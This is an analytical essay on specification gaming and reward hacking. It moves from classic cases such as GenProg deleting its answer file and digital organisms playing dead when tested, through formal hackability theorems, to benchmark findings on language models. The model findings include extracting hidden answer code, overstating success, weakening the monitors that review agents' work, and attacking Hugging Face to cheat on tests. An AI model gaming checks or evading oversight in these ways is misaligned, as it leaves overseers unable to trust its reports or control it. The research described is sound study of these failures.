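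Two entries come from Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a set of platforms. Both are from *Back to Basics* (2018), which used an evolution strategy, a method that makes random changes to a neural network's weights and moves towards the changes that score well. In the first entry, the agent lured an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent lost a life in the fall, but the points for the enemy earned it an extra life, so it could repeat this forever. This closely resembles a round trip in a market, because the agent gives up a life, gets it back, and keeps the points.

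In the second, the agent found a bug. The game failed to move on to the next round, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected nearly a million points within the time limit. But 22 of 30 test runs with the same network and different starting conditions scored low. An average is close to meaningless for a result like this. The highest Q*bert average after five hours of training was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce.

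A pinball agent found a way to score repeatedly in a loop by nudging the table. It moved the ball near a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. Pinball machines have a tilt penalty to prevent rough handling, but the agent's nudges were too gentle to trigger it. The penalty limited the size of each nudge but not the number of nudges, just as price impact limits the size of each trade but not the number of trades. The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot described earlier also belong in this group.

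### Measurements that stand in for the goal

In other cases, which don't involve repetition, the designer measures something that normally accompanies success, and the system produces that measurement in another way.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm with six joints and a three-jointed gripper that had to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on another. In the catalogued version, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the brick.

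That worked because flipping the red brick raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking it does, and flipping is much easier. The bottom face is at height zero when the brick stands upright on the table. It is one brick high when the brick either sits on a blue brick of the same size or lies upside down on the table. Krakovna and colleagues suggest two more conditions, that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one such condition.

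Researchers had made almost the same mistake nine years earlier, in 2008. They used an evolutionary algorithm to breed simulated creatures for jumping, and scored each creature on the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which raised that block without a jump.

Karl Sims bred creatures for speed in 1994, also by simulated evolution. Some grew very tall and fell over. A little mechanics shows why height pays. If a thin, uniform pole of height h topples from standing, its tip hits the ground at a speed of

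√(3gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole one metre tall, that is about 5.4 metres per second, and for one of nine metres it is about 16. Evolution could therefore buy speed simply by adding height, without inventing a way to walk. But a creature can fall only once, so a longer test would have lowered its average speed. With the boat it is the other way round, because more time makes the loop more valuable. Lengthening the test is therefore a remedy for one kind of gaming and an encouragement to the other.

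In the pancake case, a simulated cooking robot learned to throw its pancake as high as possible to maximise the time it spent away from the ground. A pancake that stays in the pan never reaches the ground, so if the reward was simply time off the ground, keeping it there was a better solution, and the one the designer wanted. The entry is a single sentence and does not include the exact reward, so some other rule may have made throwing the best choice.

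### Avoiding a loss by not playing

The game-playing program PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. Tetris can continue until the player loses, so pausing is the best strategy for a program whose only objective is to avoid losing. If losing scores −1 and an unfinished game scores 0, for example, pausing avoids the −1 that playing well would only delay.

In Road Runner, a reinforcement learning agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. It gave up progress to stay in a level it could handle. A trading agent that closed its account whenever markets became difficult would similarly avoid recording losses.

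The Go case comes from the slides of a talk about rebuilding AlphaGo. The rebuilt version learned to pass forever whenever the rules allowed it. Unlike Tetris, Go can be won, so endless passing may have been an easy policy to learn rather than the best one.

Toromanoff and colleagues explain how such a policy can arise. In the Atari games Pitfall and Tennis, an agent that tries random actions loses far more points than it gains, so it effectively learns to do nothing. In Tennis, it may never serve. The score then stays at zero, which is better than the negative scores it got from acting but far below a competent player's score. By the distinction drawn earlier for market makers that stopped trading, this is mostly a failure to learn. Researchers had introduced time limits on Atari games partly so that such games would end, but a limit does not lower the score for doing nothing, and Toromanoff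 and colleagues say that agents still learn to do nothing when there is one.

### Faults in the simulator

Some of Sims's creatures moved by clapping their body parts together, because a fault in the simulator's collision handling gave them free energy with each clap. Others twitched, which built up small numerical errors until the creatures were travelling at unrealistic speeds. The fitness function was reasonable in both cases, since it rewarded movement, but the simulator allowed movement that real physics forbids.

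A program evolved in 1998 to land aircraft received a perfect score by creating forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, a fault known as overflow. A counter with 16 binary digits, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. If smaller forces on the aircraft earn a better score, a force of 65,536 would be recorded as zero and score perfectly. A weak search that only tried slightly gentler landings would not have found this flaw, because forces must pass through a long range of very bad scores before they overflow.

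Reinforcement learning agents also exploit numerical errors. The newest entry in the 2024 copy dates from 2021 and describes the half-cheetah, a simulated robot rewarded for its forward speed. It learned to spin in a way that caused an overflow error.

Krakovna and colleagues do not expect these problems to disappear outside simulators, because they see the underlying fault as a wrong assumption about the environment. They imagine a program managing real traffic whose designers assumed that the routing system had no security holes.

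Two entries describe electronics evolved on physical hardware, so flaws in a simulator can't explain the results. In a 1997 experiment, a genetic algorithm produced a circuit that worked only when it included a logic gate that was not connected to the rest. In a 2002 experiment, the algorithm was supposed to find a circuit that generated its own oscillating signal, but it built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

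Some software faults hinder a learning system instead of helping it. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, a bug in the Atari emulator froze the game BattleZone, and 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. They warn that one such freeze can spoil a whole training run. Bugs like this never become anecdotes about clever machines, so the catalogue overrepresents faults that help the system.

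### Fooling the judge

When a designer cannot write down a good reward, people can judge the agent's behaviour instead. The usual method trains a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict those judgements, and uses its predictions as the reward. The designer no longer has to define success, but both the people and the model can be wrong.

A simulated robot hand learned to fool its human evaluators, who watched through a camera as it tried to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The reinforcement learning agent didn't need to know what an evaluator was to learn this. Some of its movements looked like grasping on a flat screen, people approved of them, and training made them more common.

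In the Atari cases, the error was in the reward model. An agent playing Hero learned to shoot at a spider and barely miss, because the model rewarded shots that looked like hits. Other agents earned reward for seeming to grab a key in Montezuma's Revenge and for seeming to capture a suspect in Private Eye. According to the entry for Montezuma's Revenge, the model also gave its reward too early. Such errors would make a near miss more valuable than a success, because the agent can shoot again at a spider it has missed, which can turn a one-off reward into a repeatable one.

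These two kinds of error need different remedies. Krakovna and colleagues note that further human feedback can correct a reward model that the agent is exploiting. A person watching Hero, for example, can see that the spider survived and rate the shot poorly. With the robot hand, more feedback from the same camera would only have reinforced the trick, so the evaluators needed a second camera.

In one evolutionary case, the gaming continued after the designer improved the test. A researcher who wanted to limit how fast digital organisms copied themselves measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" in it. He then randomised the inputs, which made the test harder to recognise, as he intended, but the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time. An organism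 that sped up half the time, for example, would pass about half of its tests and copy itself faster whenever it passed.

### Altering the check

The catalogue includes two failures of GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software by changing it and testing the results.

In the first, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in sorted order. The repaired program always produced an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. As with the Lego brick, the test was intact but measured too little. Checking that the output contained the same items as the input would have caught it.

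In the second, the test compared the program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing. A stricter comparison would not have helped, because GenProg had changed what the test compared against. The designer needed to put the file somewhere the program could not reach.

One of the oldest cases on the list is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s. According to the catalogue, it gained points by falsely inserting its name as the author of high-value items. An exchange that let traders report their own trading volume would also be open to false claims.

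Krakovna later used the catalogue to distinguish gaming from tampering. She counts the boat as gaming because its score was badly designed, and the blinking Q*bert platforms as tampering because the reward was well designed but badly implemented. This definition of tampering is wide enough that it would also cover the aircraft program and many of the other simulator faults, although none of those systems interfered with the reward process itself.

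She also wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because agents at the time had too few possible actions. GenProg came close when it deleted the file. This supports her explanation, since GenProg had more possible actions than the boat, which could only steer.

### How strong is the evidence?

The catalogue shows beyond reasonable doubt that specification gaming happens, and that it does so under many methods and with many kinds of reward. A single well-recorded case, such as CoastRunners, would be enough to prove that it happens at all. The cases run from the early 1980s to 2021, and videos or published papers document a good number of them.

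A designer can't use the catalogue to estimate how likely specification gaming is, because nobody counted the experiments in which a system did what its designer wanted. The 62 entries therefore have no denominator. Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games and their work accounts for one entry, but the rate isn't one in 61, because they were comparing algorithms and had no reason to search every game for exploits. The eight successful runs out of 30 in Q*bert do give a rate, but only for how often one trained network could trigger one bug.

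Even the number 62 is somewhat arbitrary. Seventeen of the entries come from seven projects, including three each from Sims's creatures and PlayFun. But a single entry on a hide-and-seek game describes four tricks, such as standing on a box and "surfing" it across the playing area.

Because of how people collected the cases, the catalogue probably overrepresents entertaining ones and undercounts cases overall. Lehman and colleagues describe their own collection as a "greatest hits", and Krakovna says that part of her list's appeal is that it is fun to read about AI cheating. A robot that hurls pancakes is therefore more likely to appear than a scheduling program that exploits a flaw to raise its score by 2%. Lehman and colleagues also report that researchers usually treat such episodes as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, and that most of the stories had spread only by word of mouth. The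 true number of cases must therefore be far higher than the number on any list. Dull cases are especially likely to be missing, though they could be the most expensive kind for a firm that runs a trading agent.

The sources also vary in quality. Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts and describe them as fact-checked, although some concern experiments from more than 20 years earlier. Other entries have much weaker sources. The story of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumpers comes from a tweet. Another, about an image classifier that inferred the answers from where files were stored on a hard drive, comes from a comment on the discussion site Hacker News about an article on how Microsoft ranked its employees. The summaries can be wrong even when the source is good, as in the entry on the circling bicycle.

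In a later review, Krakovna estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list, and she gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarised the cases. She thinks it caught on because it was entertaining, used a standard format and let anyone contribute. She has used it in research and in outreach, where it helps her answer people who hear of one example and reply that the designer could simply close the loophole. She argues that any one loophole may look obvious in hindsight, but 50 of them are much less so, and that closing them one at a time does not scale.

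That argument is persuasive about designers in general, and Lehman and colleagues also warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look more predictable than they were. The argument is weaker as advice on a particular task, because 50 tasks with 50 loopholes between them could each have only one. A designer who rewards trading volume needs to know how many loopholes that reward has, and whether closing one exposes another. Only a few entries bear on this. The hide-and-seek agents found several tricks in one environment, and the evolution strategy found two in Q*bert. The organisms that played dead are the most direct evidence, because after the researcher closed one loophole, they evolved to exploit another.

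## When does a higher score mean a worse result?

The recorded cases show that a system can raise its score while making the result worse, but they give a designer little help in judging a new reward before training. Two papers from 2022 address this problem. One gives the conditions a reward must meet so that a higher score never means a worse result. The other measures how often scores rose while results got worse in a set of simulations.

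This example compares three policies for the trading agent. The idle policy never trades. The useful one trades 6,000 shares a day with customers and loses half a cent a share. The churner trades 39,000 shares a day and loses $1,560, as in the earlier trading day. The stated score is the bonus of $0.05 a share minus the trading loss. The intended value is what the customer trades are worth to the designer, assumed here to be $0.02 a share, minus the same loss.

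| Policy | Stated score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Useful trader | 270 | 90 |
| Churner | 390 | −1,560 |

Switching from idleness to useful trading raises both the score and the value, but switching from useful trading to churning raises the score by 120 and lowers the value by 1,650.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

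J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the first and second reward. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Whether a higher score can mean a worse result depends on which policies the agent can choose from. The stated score and the intended value are hackable if the agent can choose any of the three policies in the table, but unhackable if it can only be idle or useful.

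In an unhackable pair, the reward can still give the same score to policies of different value. Suppose the designer rewards only shares traded with genuine customers and ignores trading costs. The useful trader scores 6,000, and the other two score zero. This pair is unhackable for the three policies, because no policy with a higher score has a lower value. But the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer staying idle to churning, although churning loses $1,560 a day.

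Skalse and colleagues show that leaving something out of a reward is sometimes safe. In their example, a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but a reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

Ignoring the differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score 2 and are worth 2.5, while the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. A designer would need to know the true values fairly well to tell these cases apart.

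### Why nearly every pair is hackable

The agent can also mix policies. For example, it could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to serve customers or churn all day. Under the reward for customer trades, this mixed policy averages 3,000, which is higher than the idle policy's zero. But its average value is (90 − 1,560)/2, or −735, which is worse than idleness. So the reward that was unhackable for three policies becomes hackable once the agent can mix them.

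Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a general proof. Their proof starts with two unhackable rewards, neither of which gives every policy the same return. There is then a policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every return in between. Any other policy therefore has the same return as one mixture under the first reward and as a possibly different mixture under the second.

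If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair is hackable. For example, idling scores the same as churning every day under the reward for customer trades, but under the intended value it scores the same as a mixture that serves customers on about 94.5% of days. Every policy avoids such a mismatch only if both rewards rank all policies identically.

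That argument works only if the agent remembers the morning's coin toss. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, would have to toss a coin again every minute, so it wouldn't produce a full day of either service or churning. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers stationary policies too. It applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank the policies identically. Potential-based shaping, described earlier, meets this condition because it preserves the ranking, but a reward that omits something the designer cares about will almost always fail to meet it.

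*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by looking at small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If every small change that improves the return under one reward also improves it under the other, the two rewards rank all policies alike. Otherwise, some small change improves one return and worsens the other.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, expecting training to discard the rest. It also applies to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

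### What changes with a finite set

The result reverses when the agent has only a finite number of policies. Every reward then forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing the first reward into one that reverses part of its ranking. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and stopping at a tie gives the second reward. The reward for customer trades is an example, since it gives idleness and churning the same score.

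The original theorem required only two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this because two policies are too few to produce an interesting case. A second reward can only rank them in the same order, in the opposite order, or equally, which makes it equivalent to the first reward, hackable, or constant. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Three policies can meet this condition.

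Finite sets of policies are not unusual, since a trading agent that never randomises and has finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies. But the theorem shows only that a safe imperfect reward exists. The designer still has to find it, and the proof gives no reason to expect that it would be trading volume.

### A cent or a fortune

The definition treats a reversal worth a cent the same as one that ruins the firm. If the designer cuts the bonus to $0.01 a share, the useful trader scores 30, the idle one 0 and the churner −1,170, which matches the order of their intended values. Yet the pair remains hackable across all policies because, as shown earlier, a bonus too small to cause churning can still lead the agent to make slightly unprofitable trades on price movements, a far smaller fault than churning.

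*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. The stated reward must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. It is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. If the useful trader is the reference and the three policies in the table are the only options, the $0.05 bonus is hackable because it leads to the churner. The $0.01 bonus is not hackable, since the useful trader scores best under it. This definition seems closer to what a designer wants to know, though it requires a reference policy worth comparing against.

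*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also measures the size of reversals, for an agent that trains in an inaccurate simulator. In a reversal, one policy beats another by more than some margin in the simulator but loses by more than that margin in reality. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula rules out reversals with a margin above about 0.09, where the highest possible return is 10. With a factor of 0.99, it rules out only margins above about 9, where the highest possible return is 100. A far-sighted agent therefore needs a much more accurate simulator, because small errors accumulate over a longer time.

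### Testing more capable agents

The theorems don't determine what training will produce, so the question needs experiments. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the best-known early ones. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and playing an Atari game. Some rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a different concept, such as average speed instead of journey time, and some measured only part of the area that mattered. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations.

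Skalse and colleagues count five of the nine cases as ones where optimising the stated reward led to reward hacking. In one traffic task, larger networks learned to stop the cars they controlled. This let other cars drive faster and raised the average speed, but it made the average commute longer.

In several of these cases, the true reward held steady or improved as capability rose, then dropped sharply when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and conclude that extending past trends is not enough to guarantee safety. A trading agent that served customers at first and discovered churning later would likewise give its designer false confidence.

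The glucose task is a less clear example. The stated reward was based on the patient's health risk, which larger networks reduced more than smaller ones did. They also gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues measured the true reward by the patient's expected cost, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more than it saved. A patient who could barely afford insulin might agree that this result was worse, but many patients and doctors would prefer the lower risk. Reducing risk and reducing cost are both reasonable goals that can conflict, so whether the agent gamed its reward depends on which one the designer intended.

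### Why correlation does not protect the designer

Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the stated reward had a strong positive correlation with the true one. They calculated the correlation by running each agent 30 times. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start, but still high. Of the cases they tested, only the traffic task with average speed as the reward had a negative correlation. Correlation was still informative, since some very highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

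In the trading example, if the useful trader handles 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 shares on different days, its intended value is 60, 90 or 120, so volume and value are perfectly correlated. A designer with only those days as data would have good reason to choose volume as the reward. But the churner's 39,000 shares lie far outside the data, and there the relationship reverses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about language models with an example in which training on a reward that looked predictive makes acceptable answers less common.

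### Catching deviant policies

In many real tasks, nobody can observe the true reward until after the harm has occurred. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether programs called detectors could spot bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. They collected 74 policies for the traffic and COVID tasks, and one of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward. The trusted policy came from a small or medium-sized network that did reasonably well. Each detector measured how far an agent's action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's in the same situations.

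The table compares two of the detectors, one that uses the average difference over a run and one that uses the range from the smallest difference to the largest. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
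|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, too narrow an area | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, different concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, different concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither measure worked in every case. The average difference did worse than guessing on COVID, where the range did best. Each row covers few policies, so some of the variation may be luck. A more basic problem is that a large difference shows only that an agent behaves differently from the trusted one, which a much better policy would also do. Using a detector in training has the same problem as Byrd's spoofing detector, because the agent may learn to evade the detector instead of avoiding the behaviour.

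### What later work adds

Later research has largely supported the finding that the gap grows as an agent optimises an imperfect reward harder. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to this gap. It also describes a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into qualities those measurements omit. For the trading agent, those qualities are availability and fair prices.

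*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies when optimizing harder for a stated reward begins to reduce the true one. It argues that, under general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimization increases or reverses exactly once. If that held for the trading agent, a designer could increase optimization gradually and stop when the intended result began to fall. But whether it holds depends on how the intended result varies with the score. If moderate volume meant good service, higher volume meant churning, and still higher volume attracted real customers, more optimization could make the result better, then worse, then better again. The designer would also need to measure the intended result, at least occasionally, to know when to stop.

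*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covers the most environments of these experiments, with 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. How often agents hacked their rewards depended on how often the rewards arrived and how closely they matched the true objective. The second factor matters most here, because it suggests that a better reward helps even if it remains hackable in the formal sense.

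The study is a poor guide to how common hacking is. Three of the 15 environments were built to provoke it. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes, and for the rest the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their own six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and report the detectors' accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes. Among those, about 78% of the episodes the detectors flagged were hacking, and the detectors caught about 82% of the hacking episodes.

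It is less settled why greater capability should make matters worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesizes that a reward compresses many qualities into one score, so good and bad behaviour can score the same, and that the bad behaviour is often easier to produce. Trading volume fits this description, because 39,000 shares score the same whether or not customers are involved. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) says the field still lacks a theory of when and why reward hacking happens.

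### Is specification gaming inevitable?

The theorems support the claim that almost every imperfect reward is hackable, at least for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The argument that hacking is inevitable also assumes that an agent optimising such a reward will find the flaw, which the theorems do not support. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

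A training run passes through only a finite series of policies, and it may never reach those where a higher score means a worse result. The definition also covers harmless reversals, in which a policy scores badly but does great good. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

Costs can also keep an agent from exploiting a loophole, as they do when the trading bonus falls to $0.01. A lack of skill can do the same, as with the broker that could not learn a good strategy even from a correct reward. The four cases in which Pan and colleagues' agents did not hack their rewards are direct evidence that an agent can optimise a flawed reward a good deal without hacking it.

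*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, provides evidence on exploration, meaning whether the agent ever tries the behaviour that would be rewarded. It describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checking program, and a secure checker tests whether a solution really works. The problems contain hints that could help a model work out the flaw. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the flawed checkers.

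The researchers expected the models to learn to hack, and tried many variations of training. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from honest but faulty solutions that the flawed checker accepted, so even this figure overstates the hacking.

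Another experiment measured models' ability to exploit a checker separately from their tendency to do so. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Knowing that the reward was flawed was therefore not enough to predict how often either model would exploit it.

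These results refute the claim that any hackable reward quickly produces hacking. They do not show that reinforcement learning is safe, because they come from a few models, one kind of task and the limited training that EleutherAI could run. The two models also differed, which is a reason not to generalise from Qwen.

An agent may also eventually find a well-hidden loophole. In a follow-up with GPT-OSS 20B, at the first saved stage of training, EleutherAI observed two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. An agent that finds an exploit once in 5,000 attempts on average has an 82% chance of missing it in 1,000 attempts, but almost no chance of missing it in 50,000. Once the agent has found the exploit, reinforcement learning can make the agent use it more often.

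The researchers did not test that last step in the follow-up, because they trained the model directly on examples of exploits. At an early stage, the model's written reasoning did not mention exploiting anything in 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits. Later, when exploits were common, the figure was 16.7%. An agent may therefore find its first exploits by accident, just as a trading agent could buy and sell the same lot by chance and collect the bonus.

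Designers would like to know how rare an exploit is before a long training run. EleutherAI tried to estimate this by starting the model's reasoning with text that encouraged exploits, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first stage, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The trend in the estimates predicted which kinds of exploit would become common. However, this was an easy test with only 16 cases, and most of the negative cases came from models that had not been trained to exploit anything.

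## Do agents that can read the instructions still exploit their wording?

The reinforcement learning agent in the constructed example learns only from a numerical reward, which doesn't include the firm's reason for wanting volume. A language model doing the same job could read that reason in an instruction such as "Trade at least 39,000 shares today, so that customers can always find someone to trade with." If asked, the model can explain that the firm wants to serve customers, and that buying and selling the same lot all day would not do so. If it trades that way anyway to reach the target, a misunderstanding of the firm's purpose does not explain its behavior.

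Language models do still exploit their tasks in this way, but the rate varies enormously between models and between tests.

### The latest measurements

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% according to iAfrica and 0.7% according to Gray Swan's announcement. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

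Gray Swan describes a hack as exploiting a weakness in the objective or the evaluation criteria, so an honest attempt that fails does not count. One hack in 25 attempts would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran each scenario several times. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model games one scenario nearly every time and the others never, or that it games every scenario about once in 25 attempts. A firm would want to know which, because a loophole that a model uses every time is much easier to notice in testing.

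Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control over them.

Six months earlier, an OpenAI model had done much worse on a different test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

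The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Neither assumption is safe, because an attempt in which the model finds the answer in a file doesn't show whether it could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

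The difference between the June and December results may reflect better training at OpenAI, but the tests differed as well as the models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from nearby files. Models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. A low rate of hacking on one set of 25 scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave on a harder job.

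METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This is a reason to check a low rate of misbehaviour carefully, but not to treat every improvement as a bad sign.

### Tests and ordinary work

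Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests usually decide whether an answer is right. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

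That figure needs careful interpretation, because retrieving a published fix counts as cheating only because the benchmark was meant to test whether the model could write one. An engineer who looks up a published fix for a customer's problem has done the job. But a model that alters the tests so that broken code passes has not done what a customer or an examiner wants.

Cheating also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the processes that monitor or review their work. Rogero reports high rates of both, and nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. In an extreme case, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other targets in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

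It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking in more capable models. Rogero is more confident that the hacks have become more sophisticated, and the cases in the review support that. Greater ability makes new exploits possible but also makes honest solutions easier, so there is no strong reason to expect the rate of cheating to move in one direction.

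### Asking a model not to cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is the best-known early evidence that models that exploit their tasks have often understood them, so clearer instructions may not help. Models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task setup to get impossibly high scores. They showed awareness that the user did not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

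METR also tried adding requests to the prompt. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Request added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The 95% is the most surprising figure, because that request comes closest to stating the intended result plainly. It doesn't show that the request made matters worse, because the number of attempts may have been small. All five figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit as few as 20 attempts for each prompt. With 20 attempts, the gap between 80% and 95% is three attempts, which could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

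These were 2025 models, and newer ones may respond better. METR says the exact wording of a task and the surrounding prompt can affect how often a model cheats.

### Finding loopholes in written rules

The trading firm's instruction is a small example of a written incentive rule, and the closest experiment on such rules is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). It uses 72 simulated settings, each with a written regulation and a rule for awarding points. Thirty-two are based on real rules, including airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, with loopholes that later amendments closed. The researchers removed the amendments to see whether a model would find the same loopholes again. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

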